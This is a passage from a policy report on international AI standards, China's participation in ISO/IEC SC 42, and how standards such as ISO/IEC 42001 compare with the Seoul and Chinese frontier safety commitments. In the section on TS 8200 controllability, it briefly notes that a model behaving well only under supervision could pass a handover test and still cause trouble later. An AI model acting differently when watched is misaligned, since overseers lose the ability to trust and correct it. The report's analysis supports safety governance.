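The academy released its two standards on 16 April 2024, only eight days after the date on SAC's form. But SC 42's members couldn't vote on China's proposal until October, six months after the academy's release. The regulator can still defend its claim, because the academy's standards are about security testing and come from outside the main international bodies.

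SC 42 had also started work on generative AI before China's proposal. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) is an amendment that adds generative AI to the committee's basic vocabulary. The project was already approved when SAC completed its form, and SAC relied on it for the definition of generative AI. Its enquiry ballot had closed by November 2025, so it is further along than TS 25568. However, the amendment defines terms, which few people would call governance.

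Supporters of Singapore's newer project also call it a first. SmartCitiesWorld reported that Singapore had proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on methods for testing generative AI, and that experts discussed it at SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026. The proposal covers benchmarking, in which testers give different systems the same tasks and compare the results, and red teaming. The article calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. The academy's 2024 standards make that doubtful unless "its kind" means a standard from ISO and IEC.

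China's claim therefore holds on a narrow reading, but it is weak evidence of influence. Singapore's project is more useful for comparing how countries lead. Its government had already developed a testing toolkit called AI Verify, a starter kit for checking applications built on language models, and a programme for trying out AI assurance in practice. SC 42's members can check how these worked before accepting similar methods in a standard. SAC supplied a list of risks without methods. The two documents could complement each other, since Singapore's covers the testing that the outline of TS 25568 barely covers.

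### One text for SC 42 and another for China

China's mirror committee discussed its own standard on generative AI risk in December 2025, more than four months before TS 25568 reached the committee stage. SESEC reports that the subject dominated the trustworthiness group's meeting. The main drafters of the Chinese proposal, from Alibaba Cloud, were also contributing to the SC 42 text and wanted the two projects to run on similar schedules.

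When asked whether China would adopt the international text, an expert from Alibaba Cloud replied that its specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The drafters would keep the framework but change too much else for the national standard to count as even a modified adoption of TS 25568. Even so, most of the Chinese experts were enthusiastic, and many wanted to publish the national standard before SC 42 finished.

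The expert's answer is striking because SC 42 hadn't settled the specifications yet. Alibaba's engineer was leading the project and could have argued for a text that the company could use unchanged in China, though other members might well have refused to write Chinese content rules into an international document. The drafters may have accepted from the start that they would need a general text for SC 42 and a more specific one for China.

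According to SESEC, China's cybersecurity committee released its security requirements for generative AI services in March 2024 and soon began turning them into a national standard. SAC's form for TS 25568 came about a month after the March release, so the drafters knew from the start that Chinese providers would also have domestic requirements to meet.

The mirror committee has treated another SC 42 text similarly. In October 2025 China published a national standard, GB/T 46347, for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. Its description of the process follows ISO/IEC 23894, but it has its own risk levels and quantitative method for rating a product. SESEC says it is neither an adoption nor a modification of the international standard. Chinese drafters evidently find SC 42's general structure useful but prefer to write the measurable parts themselves.

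Leading the development of TS 25568 doesn't oblige China or Alibaba to follow it. National adoption is optional, and a project leader makes no promise on an employer's behalf. China could even be freer than European members that only vote, because those members would have to adopt the text nationally if CEN made it a European standard.

The Chinese version won't necessarily be weaker, since SESEC doesn't say which specifications the expert had in mind. The changes could make the standard stricter, for example by adding grades of risk like those in GB/T 46347 or by turning guidance into requirements. They could also replace attention to CBRN knowledge with more checks on political content. To find out, foreign members would need to compare how the two finished texts treat the dangers that worry them.

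The international text could still affect what Chinese developers do. If the national standard keeps its framework, a company in Hangzhou would work through much the same list of risks as one in Berlin, possibly including CBRN knowledge and uncontrollable autonomy. Chinese developers could easily ignore TS 25568, but the national version may have more force. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026), discussing another voluntary AI standard, describes an established pattern of such standards becoming practical conditions for entering the Chinese market, which few Chinese developers could ignore.

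With separate texts, companies that serve several markets would save less work than the Global Times writer hoped. They could still reuse their descriptions of a model and its known limits, but would probably have to run at least some tests twice.

### An earlier Chinese-led standard on control

China also led ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It addresses whether a person, or another system acting for them, can take control when necessary. Whoever is in control must be able to observe the system's state and change it. The specification also covers how control passes from one party to another, what resources the transfer takes, how to handle uncertainty during it, and how to check that the arrangements work.

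The approach in TS 8200 suits a vehicle or an industrial robot better than a frontier language model. An engineer can define the states of a robot arm and test whether a stop command works in each of them. A language model's state is much harder to determine, and a model that behaves well only under supervision could pass a handover test and still cause trouble later. The outline of TS 25568 describes that problem, but TS 8200 contains more guidance on how to regain control.

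TS 8200 has been available for about two years, long enough for developers to start using it, but SESEC doesn't name any that do. A Chinese company that wanted credit for its country's work on controllability could publish how its own systems meet the specification without holding a post in SC 42.

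## Do current AI standards cover what the safety commitments promise?

SC 42 hasn't published its text on generative AI risks yet, so a developer that wants to show safe practice through an international standard has to use more general ones. Three come close to the commitments. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. Together they cover most of the organisational commitments, but they don't oblige a company to hold back a dangerous model, which is the most demanding promise in the Seoul text.

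### What the companies promised

In the UK government's text, the Seoul signatories promise to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They promise to say which mitigations will keep a model's risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

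The remaining promises concern accountability. Signatories promise to assign responsibilities and resources, publish a safety framework, and report publicly on how they carry it out. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all", so a company with no outside review could keep this promise by saying so. A separate list of good practices includes internal and external red teaming.

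By signing the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have already promised to contribute to international standards on AI risk and to take them into account. The text doesn't define what counts as a contribution.

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the Chinese promises in English. Companies promise to name a leader for AI safety, set up a specialist team, manage risk from development to deployment, and red-team their models before each release or update. They also promise several things that the Seoul text barely mentions or leaves out, such as guarding training data against poisoning, running regular penetration tests on their infrastructure, and taking "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases. The 17 signatories include Huawei, Baidu, iFlytek, MiniMax and 01.AI (some under their registered names), but not WeBank.

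The Chinese text has no promise to stop. Companies define "realistic safety risk baselines", which sound like thresholds, but the text doesn't say what a company must do when a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy and didn't want to seem to overregulate it. The companies promise to disclose their safety measures, but not to publish a framework. They also promise research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, so the text covers more than ordinary product security.

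### Assessing risks and setting thresholds

ISO/IEC 42001 is the most useful of the three standards for this comparison because it contains requirements, while the other two only give advice. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

A company that follows 42001 must assess risks at planned intervals and whenever it proposes or makes a significant change. It must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and a separate impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse. This matches much of the Seoul promise, but the company chooses the intervals, so it needn't test a model during training. It has to estimate the likelihood of a harm only "where applicable", and it could use that exception for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no past rate to work from. The standard's examples of harm to society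 include greenhouse gas emissions, election misinformation and bias in criminal justice, but not help with making weapons.

The impact assessment standard, 42005, provides some of the method. ISO (2025) describes it as guidance on how AI systems and their foreseeable applications may affect people. DIN's contents list shows a section on system failures and foreseeable misuse, another on measures to address harms, and an annex on using the standard with 42001.

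On thresholds, 42001 requires a company to write its own criteria to help separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, an August 2026 comparison of AI governance rules, notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law, and contrasts this with the EU's approach. The Seoul signatories also choose their own thresholds, but they have to publish them with reasons and examples, which 42001 does not require. They are also supposed to consult trusted outsiders such as their home governments.

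The standard directs a company to identify risks according to a system's intended use and the setting in which people will use it. This approach fits general-purpose models badly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five American developers' safety frameworks with international risk standards, mainly ISO/IEC 23894 and its parent, ISO 31000. According to the paper, it is uncertain how a developer should define the context of a model that has no single application. Its suggestions include monitoring how people use the model after release, but this comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

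The developers' own frameworks are also weak on thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against criteria for good risk management. The median score was 18 per cent, and no company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all become more careless without any exceeding its threshold. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A signatory that replaced its Seoul framework with 42001 would lose a published threshold, though these thresholds are often vague.

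### Reducing risks and stopping

Under 42001, a company must plan how to treat its risks and check that the plan works. The standard lists 38 controls, on subjects from data quality to suppliers, and the company compares its own measures with them. It can omit any control if it records a justification in its statement of applicability. The controls on testing, deployment plans and information for users can all be omitted this way.

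In ISO 31000, "treating" a risk can mean reducing it, transferring it to somebody else or accepting it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) therefore uses the narrower term "mitigation". Insurance might be a sensible treatment for a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, but it does not help the victims of a biological attack.

The gap is widest on the promise to stop. Under ISO/IEC 42001, designated managers approve the plan for treating risks and accept whatever risk remains. If a system fails the company's own criteria, the guidance is to reconsider or manage the deficiencies, so the company can change the intended use or the performance target and continue. ISO 31000 lists abandoning a risky activity as one of several possible treatments. A developer could therefore find that its model gave serious help to someone making a weapon, have the designated managers accept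 the risk, and release the model without breaching 42001.

### Publishing and outside scrutiny

Under the standard, a company has to make its AI policy available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and it decides who sees its impact assessments. The standard requires internal audits, which outsiders may carry out on the company's behalf, but does not require independent testing of models. Ziosi and colleagues consider third-party testing crucial for frontier AI and found that risk management standards rarely include it.

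The table sets out the results. "Optional" means that 42001 lists a control that a company may exclude with a reason.

| Promise | Made in | ISO/IEC 42001 | Guidance in 23894 and 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | Both | Requires assessment, but the company sets the timing | Advises it in both |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Seoul; looser "baselines" in the Chinese text | Requires the company's own criteria | 23894 advises on risk criteria; 42005 on thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses |
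| Publish thresholds with reasons and examples | Seoul | Omits | General advice on communication |
| Plan and carry out mitigations | Both | Requires, but leaves the content open | Advises it in both |
| Stop if the risk stays too high | Seoul | Omits; managers may accept the risk | One option among several |
| Assign responsibility for safety | Both | Requires | Advises it in both |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | Omits | General advice on communication |
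| Explain what part outsiders play | Seoul | Omits | 23894 advises consulting outside groups |
| Red-team models | Both | Testing is optional; no control for red teaming | 23894 prescribes no particular test |
| Protect training data | Chinese | Data controls are optional | General advice on data risks |
| Run penetration tests on infrastructure | Chinese | No control for it | 23894 prescribes no particular test |
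| Take safety measures for open-source releases | Chinese | No control for it | 23894 has little on release methods |

### What a certificate shows

A company can follow 42001 without telling anybody, or it can pay a certification body to check that it does. The auditors first review the company's documents and readiness, then test whether staff work as the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

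Most of the evidence is records. An auditor would expect to see the scope of the management system, the AI policy, the risk criteria, the results of risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability, proof of staff competence, and minutes of management reviews. The auditor can also interview engineers and follow one system through the process. If the company's procedure requires a safety test before release and nobody ran it, that is a nonconformity, which the company must correct and whose cause it must look for.

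ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. According to ISO (2025), it adds requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the consistency of their results to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the market is new and needs specific criteria for staff competence. BSI, both Britain's national standards body and a seller of certification, spoke of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It had itself certified companies, including KPMG Australia, before 42006 existed. Auditors who issued certificates in 2024 had no AI-specific standard of competence to meet, though those certificates aren't necessarily worse than later ones.

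Even an excellent auditor would check the company's process, not its model. Suppose a developer decides that its model may help users make a pathogen if a rival's model gives the same help. It compares the two models, records the result and has a manager sign it. The auditor might think the criterion foolish, but the standard doesn't prescribe a better one, so the certificate would accurately show that the developer had criteria and applied them.

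Scope can make a certificate even less informative. Under 42001, "organisation" can refer to only the part of a company that the management system covers, and "top management" to the people who run that part. A company could certify the division that sells cloud services and leave out the laboratory that trains its models. It would be allowed to display the certificate, and a customer who didn't read the scope could easily think it covered the laboratory.

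It is not yet clear which Chinese frontier developers hold certificates, what the certificates cover or when they were first issued. A foreign government that wanted to count certification as evidence of safety would need to see each certificate's scope, date and issuing body. For Alibaba, it would have to check whether the scope included training and releasing Qwen models or only running AI services for cloud customers. A startup like Zhipu has fewer separate businesses, so its certificate would be more likely to cover its frontier models.

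### How China takes up international standards

A country can adopt an international standard as it is or with changes. The Bureau of Indian Standards made an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, changing little beyond the references to "International Standard" and the decimal marker. In a modified adoption, the national body may change technical content but must identify and explain the differences. If it only borrows ideas from the international standard, the result is a separate national standard.

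A developer that works to China's national edition of 42001 has the same freedom to choose its own risk criteria. According to SESEC, China's planned standard for grading how well companies use AI builds on a January 2025 association standard that referred to 42001's frameworks. A high grade would reflect a company's progress in using AI and wouldn't show that its models were safe.

GB/T 46347-2025, the separate Chinese standard that borrows from 23894, also sets out what a company must be able to do to manage risk. Developers, users and outside assessors can all apply it. Its method for calculating a product's risk level could make Chinese practice easier to compare than practice under 23894, which ISO (2023) describes as guidance that any organisation can customise. Foreign experts would still need to know how the calculation treats a rare catastrophe. Depending on how the standard combines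 the elements of risk, a product could get a low average score while posing one very serious danger.

China's three national standards on large models from December 2025 deal with models directly. They cover general requirements, testing methods, and the maturity of a provider's service. Siemens was the only foreign company to help with the first two. SESEC relays CESI's claim that the standards form the country's first national framework for evaluating large models, including their safety. They are tied to Chinese rules on generative AI and synthetic media, so "safety" may mean mainly lawful content. Still, testing a model is closer to what the commitments call for than auditing a company's paperwork. CAICT, the institute behind the Chinese commitments, has also published results from its own security evaluations of coding models, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

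These separate texts make compliance harder to use as evidence abroad. A foreign government can read 42001 and know what a Chinese certificate holder had to do. For GB/T 46347, it would first have to compare the Chinese text with 23894 and work out which differences matter.

### Could compliance replace a commitment?

Compliance with 42001 could replace much of the Chinese commitments. A certified company must have someone responsible for its AI management system, a process for assessing risks and a plan for treating them. These requirements cover most of the first Chinese promise. The company would still have to add red teaming, penetration tests and safeguards for open releases. Compliance is a poor substitute for the Seoul commitments because it leaves out the promise to stop and the duty to publish.

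Certification to 42001 would at least bring in an auditor, which neither set of commitments does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardised external audits of company safety frameworks. Developers also need help with the organisational matters that 42001 handles best. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, risk governance had the widest gap of any criterion between the median score (20 per cent) and the best (75 per cent). Good governance can't make up for a missing danger threshold, but it makes a company less likely to forget to apply one it has set.

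The standard and the Seoul commitments could work together. A company decides which outside expectations its management system will address, and its internal audits must check its own rules and the standard's. If Zhipu wrote its Seoul thresholds into the system, with a rule against releasing any model above them, releasing such a model would be a nonconformity that an external auditor could find. Zhipu could still rewrite the rule beforehand, as long as it planned the change properly. The Seoul text requires signatories to announce changes of approach and give their reasons, so Zhipu would need both the certificate and the public promise.

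For frontier models, the most important omission from current standards is the promise to stop. Most of the other requirements produce information, and a company can gather that information and still release the model. Independent testing of dangerous abilities is the second most important, because a threshold is useful only if a test can reliably show whether a model has reached it. Publication matters partly because it lets outsiders notice when a company lowers its threshold.

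Safeguards for open releases matter almost as much for Chinese developers, but neither the standards nor the commitments cover them in much detail. The control on operation in ISO/IEC 42001 is written for systems that the provider can monitor, repair and update, which a developer can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

### Standards for frontier models

Several projects could fill these gaps. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards link thresholds to the severity and likelihood of harm, specify when a developer must bring in outside experts, and set out in advance how the developer could respond, including by stopping development or withholding release. They also warn that ISO reviews its standards every five years, while frontier AI changes much faster.

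James Gealy of SaferAI, the memo's second author, could act on some of this. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) lists him as editor of two SC 42 projects. One is ISO/IEC 42119-8, the text on benchmarking and red teaming that Singapore proposed, which could supply a test method that 42001 lacks. The other is a preliminary project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, which SC 42's members have yet to approve for full drafting. It might include thresholds and a duty to stop, though the title alone doesn't establish that it will cover either.

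The United States has begun a project that is closer to the Seoul commitments. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced work on a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, such as advanced cybersecurity and biological threats, through every stage of the risk management process. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, supports the work. The standard is American for now, but if SC 42 took it up, Chinese developers would be commenting on a draft written by others, much as they did with 42001.

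## Can a place in a standards body be made conditional on safety practice?

If SC 42 takes up a frontier safety standard, SAC can send engineers from any Chinese company to help draft it, regardless of the company's safety practices. ITU-T and IEEE SA have no safety test for participants either. Members have more freedom in choosing who chairs a group or leads a project, so a safety condition would have to apply mainly to those posts.

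### Who could refuse a Chinese expert?

In 2000, the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade set out six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international. ISO and IEC list them at the front of their rulebook. Under the openness principle, an international standards body should be open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, at every stage of its work. China's relevant body is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), so the principle protects the country's seat rather than any one company's.

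A standards body that restricts which countries can join risks losing its international status under WTO law. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over tuna labels that a dolphin-protection agreement was not an international standards body, because other countries could join only by invitation. If SC 42 admitted only countries whose developers passed a safety test, governments could lose their main legal reason to base regulations on its standards.

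ISO and IEC give every national body the right to take part in committees, and SAC can appoint experts without approval from SC 42 or a working group's convenor. If an expert stops taking part and SAC has no satisfactory explanation, the ISO or IEC central office removes the expert, and SAC can't reappoint them to the group for a year. A country that hosts a meeting can refuse an expert a visa, but ISO and IEC ask committees to offer remote attendance where possible.

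The codes of conduct wouldn't help exclude a careless company. KAN's *ISO adopts new Code of Ethics and Conduct*, from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, describes the code of February 2023 as principles for people acting for or on behalf of ISO. An expert could breach such a code by misbehaving at a meeting, but their employer could not breach it by releasing a dangerous model. Under ISO's (2020) guidance on an earlier code, the possible responses to a breach ranged from training to replacing the person or ending support for their participation. The national bodies concerned and the committee's leadership chose the response for convenors and project leaders. IEC (2021) rules out complaints that seek an advantage for an organisation, so a rival company could hardly use the complaints procedure to remove Alibaba's project leader over the safety of Qwen.

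The ITU's constitution gives every member state the right to take part in the union's meetings, and other states have no procedure for expelling one. A Chinese company normally needs its government's approval to become a Sector Member, and the government can later withdraw the company. Beijing could therefore make a Chinese company's ITU-T membership depend on its safety record, but foreign governments could not.

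IEEE SA promises that anyone with a material interest in a standard can participate. But IEEE is an American association, so American law can override that promise. In SC 42, by contrast, only SAC has full discretion to keep a Chinese engineer out of a working group.

### Huawei's reviewers and Russia's experts

In 2019 IEEE restricted people because of their employer. On 16 May the US Department of Commerce put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. Exporters generally need a licence to supply American technology to anyone on the list. Six days later IEEE issued a statement and barred Huawei staff from editing and reviewing papers for its journals. According to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*, the China Computer Federation responded that it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division.

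IEEE (2019) replaced the statement on 2 June, after 11 days. It did so after the US government clarified that export controls did not cover IEEE's publishing (South China Morning Post, *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*, 2019). IEEE said members could take part in all its activities, whoever employed them (China Daily, *IEEE lifts ban on peer review by Huawei employees*, 2019). Its president emailed members the same day, and a recipient forwarded the message to the group that writes the Wi-Fi standards (Moura, *A message from the IEEE President*, 2019).

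The limits concerned journals rather than standards, and IEEE imposed them because it feared breaking the law. Even so, a Chinese professional society retaliated within days. A restriction based on safety would probably provoke a similar reaction if it targeted one Chinese company, especially if American companies with equally poor records kept their places.

Huawei's listing caused more lasting trouble for American companies in standards work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, described what happened in the Federal Register (2024). It first issued a temporary licence so that companies could keep developing 5G standards alongside Huawei. In June 2020 it let them share certain low-level technology with Huawei in standards bodies. But many were still unsure what they could say when other listed companies were present, and some stopped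 sharing information. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a worse place to hold meetings.

In September 2022 the bureau extended the permission to other companies, but only those listed under one section of the export rules. Since June 2020 the bureau had listed more than 400 organisations under other sections. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it away from any meeting a listed company might attend.

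In July 2024 the bureau exempted much of standards work from the export rules. The exemption covers technology and software that are not on the control list or are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, as well as certain cryptographic items. The work must be for a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish. The bureau concluded that losing American leadership in standards was a far greater threat to national security than releasing low-level technology to listed companies.

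This history is evidence against excluding Chinese participants on safety grounds, because much of the harm fell on American companies. It is weaker evidence against asking for safety disclosures, which wouldn't limit what other companies could say in a meeting.

ISO also kept working with Russian experts after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A month later, Mujica (2022), ISO's secretary-general, told members that ISO would remain an open and neutral platform and that each country or region had to assess its own sanctions. ANSI was advising Americans that they could keep working with Russians if the process stayed open and nobody shared proprietary or controlled information. European Commission officials had informally said that Europeans could attend technical meetings with Russians present, though the Commission had not taken a final position. If ISO stayed open to Russian experts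 then, its members are very unlikely to exclude Chinese engineers for working at a company that hasn't published a safety framework.

### Zhipu: a Seoul signatory on the Entity List

Less than eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the US government put it and nine related companies on the Entity List. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), the government accused them of advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice does not mention the commitments. Exporters now need a licence to supply Zhipu with any item covered by US export rules, and the government refuses applications by default.

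Zhipu responded that its addition to the US entity list had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. It also promised to keep taking part in global AI and to follow "the highest safety standards" (statement reproduced in Geopolitechs, 2025). MLex expected the listing to affect business confidence and work with foreign partners (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025).

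The listing doesn't keep Zhipu out of SC 42. If SAC nominated a Zhipu engineer, the engineer could join a working group, and American members could discuss the draft with them under the July 2024 exemption. The Americans would have to be more careful with anything the exemption doesn't cover. For example, a standard on testing for dangerous cyber abilities might draw on attack techniques that the United States controls more tightly.

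Zhipu's case also suggests how little an American standards official could promise a developer. The official could praise Zhipu's safety framework and get ANSI to back its engineer for a post, but Zhipu would probably value removal from the list much more. Removal requires a unanimous vote by a committee with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, although a majority is enough to add a company. The government was judging Zhipu's military ties and not its safety practice, so the listing doesn't prove that Washington thought the Seoul commitments worthless. But it does mean a good safety record wouldn't protect a company from the measures that worry it most.

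### Five weaker ties

Other arrangements would leave access open and use safety practice as a reason for support, or would tie a safety promise to a standard. The last column separates published proposals and existing practice from illustrations, which are hypothetical designs based on the rules.

| Tie | Who decides | Do the rules permit it? | Value to a developer | How to meet it on paper only | Status |
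|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates for convenor or project leader disclose their employer's safety practice | SC 42's members, after a nomination | Yes, as a reason for a vote; a formal requirement needs a rule change | High if it wants the post, otherwise almost none | Publish a vague framework and ignore it | Illustration |
| Proposals come with test evidence | SC 42's participating members | Yes, as a reason for a vote | Moderate, since it helps a proposal pass | Choose easy tests or leave out bad results | Illustration |
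| A private consortium sets safety conditions for members | The consortium | Yes, within competition and export law | Potentially high for a company that SAC doesn't nominate | Submit a framework that has no effect on releases | In use in a loose form |
| Government AI safety institutes supply drafts | The institutes and national bodies | Yes | Low to moderate, because the benefit is indirect | Let the institute test only a weaker model | Fort proposes the route; linking it to a developer's record is an illustration |
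| Commitments name standards that signatories must meet | Whoever writes the commitment | Yes; standards bodies have no say | Moderate, since signatories would want to shape the text | Certify a division that doesn't train models | Illustration |

### Conditions on posts and proposals

SC 42's members can already ask candidates for convenor about safety before they vote, though nobody can make a candidate answer. The selection criteria in the ISO/IEC rulebook include a good reputation in the sector, and national bodies should consider a candidate's current role and career. A member could reasonably take these to include how the candidate's employer handles dangerous models. The criteria don't cover project leaders, but the committee appoints them and can ask them similar questions, which they can also decline to answer.

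A formal requirement would need a change to the rulebook. Any national body or committee can request a change online, but the technical management boards of both ISO and IEC must approve it. The boards would probably insist on the same rule for every country, with an exemption for academics and others whose employers don't train advanced models.

The boards would then have to define an advanced model, which could take a long time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties. Most of the proposals set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. These thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. A low threshold would cover many more companies, while a high one could miss a developer that trained a dangerous model efficiently.

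Judging candidates by their employers can also be unfair. An engineer who works on data formats may have had no say in a decision to release a model, though the employer's record is more relevant in a group that writes safety tests.

Members could make the request informally, without changing the rules. A delegation might then make it only to Chinese candidates, who would have good grounds to complain of discrimination. For the request to be credible, the countries making it would have to announce it in advance and apply it to their own companies.

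Asking for test evidence would be easier to justify. A proposer already has to document the case for a project, and the committee's leadership can add comments and recommendations to the proposal form. A member could vote against a proposal that had no test results and give that as its reason. To satisfy that member, the proposer might run the method on several companies' models and publish the cases where it failed. Experts wanted something similar from the NSA when they asked it to explain its ciphers.

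Results from the proposer's own laboratory wouldn't settle the matter. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a test can significantly affect a model's score. They quote the UK's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations can't yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

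Other laboratories could repeat the tests while the working group drafts the text. ISO and IEC make this easier by excluding time spent on testing between laboratories from a project's 36-month limit. A government safety institute would suit this role because it has less to gain from a particular result than a competitor does.

This condition would reward skill in testing, which doesn't guarantee caution. A company could contribute an excellent method for finding dangerous abilities and still release a model that has them. But test evidence helps members judge the draft they are considering, so more of them would probably insist on it than on a safety framework.

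### Routes around the national body

Private consortia can choose their members more freely than ISO can. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they limited membership to frontier model developers that showed a strong commitment to safety. A consortium could make this condition more precise, for instance by requiring a published safety framework and a yearly outside review.

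Such a consortium could also give Chinese developers a way into SC 42 that doesn't depend on SAC. If it obtained category A liaison status, engineers from its member companies could join working groups and lead projects. To qualify, the consortium would have to be open to members worldwide or across a broad region, and two-thirds of SC 42's participating members that vote would have to approve it. SAC would have only one vote. For DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no known role in China's delegation, this might be the most valuable of the five ties, if they wanted a role in SC 42 at all.

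In practice, few Chinese companies would want to bypass SAC without official approval. An American consortium would also have to be careful with Zhipu, because the July 2024 exemption covers only standards work. Sharing unpublished safety research with a company on the Entity List might still need a licence. Competitors that wrote a safety condition excluding their rivals could also face trouble under competition law.

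ISO and IEC workshops are another route for companies without a nomination. A company can propose a workshop, and if the technical management board approves, any organisation can register for it. ISO or IEC publishes the resulting text once the participants agree, without a vote by countries. The text lasts for up to six years unless ISO or IEC turns it into another kind of document. Organisers can limit the number of participants, for example to two from each company, but the rules don't provide for excluding a developer over its safety record. Organisers could still ask for a safety framework from anyone who wanted to lead a drafting team.

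### Three models for AI safety institutes

Fort has proposed three ways for government AI safety institutes to take part in international standard-setting. Fort compares them by how quickly they could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept the results, and how much expertise the participants would bring. The proposal concerns who prepares the drafts, which could affect how much a careful developer's work counts, but it doesn't make any developer's standing depend on its conduct.

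In one model, the institutes of the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration would write standards together and could later submit them to SC 42. Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration, which is separate from the companies' Seoul commitments. Fort expects this group to be fast and expert, and considers it suited to sensitive subjects such as safety thresholds. Its weakness is legitimacy, because China and other countries outside the group might reject its standards. Even a Chinese developer with a very good safety record could do little to earn influence here, because its government would have no part in the drafting.

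Another model would include China, either with the whole group or in talks with the United States alone. Fort suggests using this model for trust-building standards, such as incident response plans, and names CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as possible Chinese counterparts. The main obstacle is American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies.

This model has the best chance of linking to the Chinese commitments, because CAICT founded the alliance behind them. For example, CAICT could test the signatories' models and bring the methods that worked into the talks. The draft would then reflect the testing experience of any developer that gave CAICT full access. Foreign institutes would need to check the results, though, since CAICT also wants its alliance and its members to look good.

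In the most inclusive model, the institutes would work through the existing SC 42. They would advise their national bodies and might get their own staff nominated to working groups. Their advice could reduce industry's influence over a country's position. Fort considers this model the easiest to put into practice and the most widely accepted, but also the slowest.

Fort sees the models as complementary. A small group of institutes could prepare a test method, discuss it with Chinese counterparts, and then take it to SC 42. Chinese developers could help at the discussion stage by letting the method be tried on their models. In return, they would get some say before SC 42 began its own drafting, though the institutes could still ignore their comments.

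### Commitments that name standards

A safety commitment could also require signatories to meet particular standards. The Seoul text mentions international standards but doesn't name any. A new edition of it could name SC 42's standard on red teaming once that standard is finished. Developers that expected to sign would then have a reason to help write the standard, even if they had never been interested in a post in SC 42.

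Scholefield and colleagues propose a much stricter treaty, under which developers that trained models above a set amount of computation would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of safety institutes could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty wouldn't reward anyone with a standards post, but auditors would need agreed methods, and developers would want a say in those.

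However, naming a standard in a commitment gives developers a reason to weaken the standard, because a vague text is easier to comply with. This matters most while the standard is still a draft, so whoever writes the commitment would do better to name finished standards. They could also leave thresholds to the safety institutes and let developers concentrate on the test methods.

### A developer asks to lead a project

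Suppose a startup in Hangzhou that trains frontier models wants to lead an SC 42 project on testing for dangerous cyber abilities. SAC agrees to file the proposal and nominates one of the startup's engineers as project leader. Before the ballot, Britain, Canada and Singapore announce that they will support a nominee from a frontier developer, whatever its country, only if the company has published a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company tests for severe risks, which results would stop a release, and who decides.

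The three countries couldn't enforce this by themselves. Fort counted 39 participating members in August 2024. If all 39 voted yes or no, the proposal would need 26 votes to pass, and 14 votes against would block it. The three countries would have more leverage over the promises required of experts, because few countries have engineers who have tested frontier models for these abilities.

If the startup publishes a framework, its engineer has a good chance of getting the role and leading the drafting for about three years. The startup can then propose tests it already runs. SAC gains another Chinese-led project and finds experts more easily. The three countries gain a public document they can compare with the startup's later releases, and the other members get a draft from people experienced in the subject.

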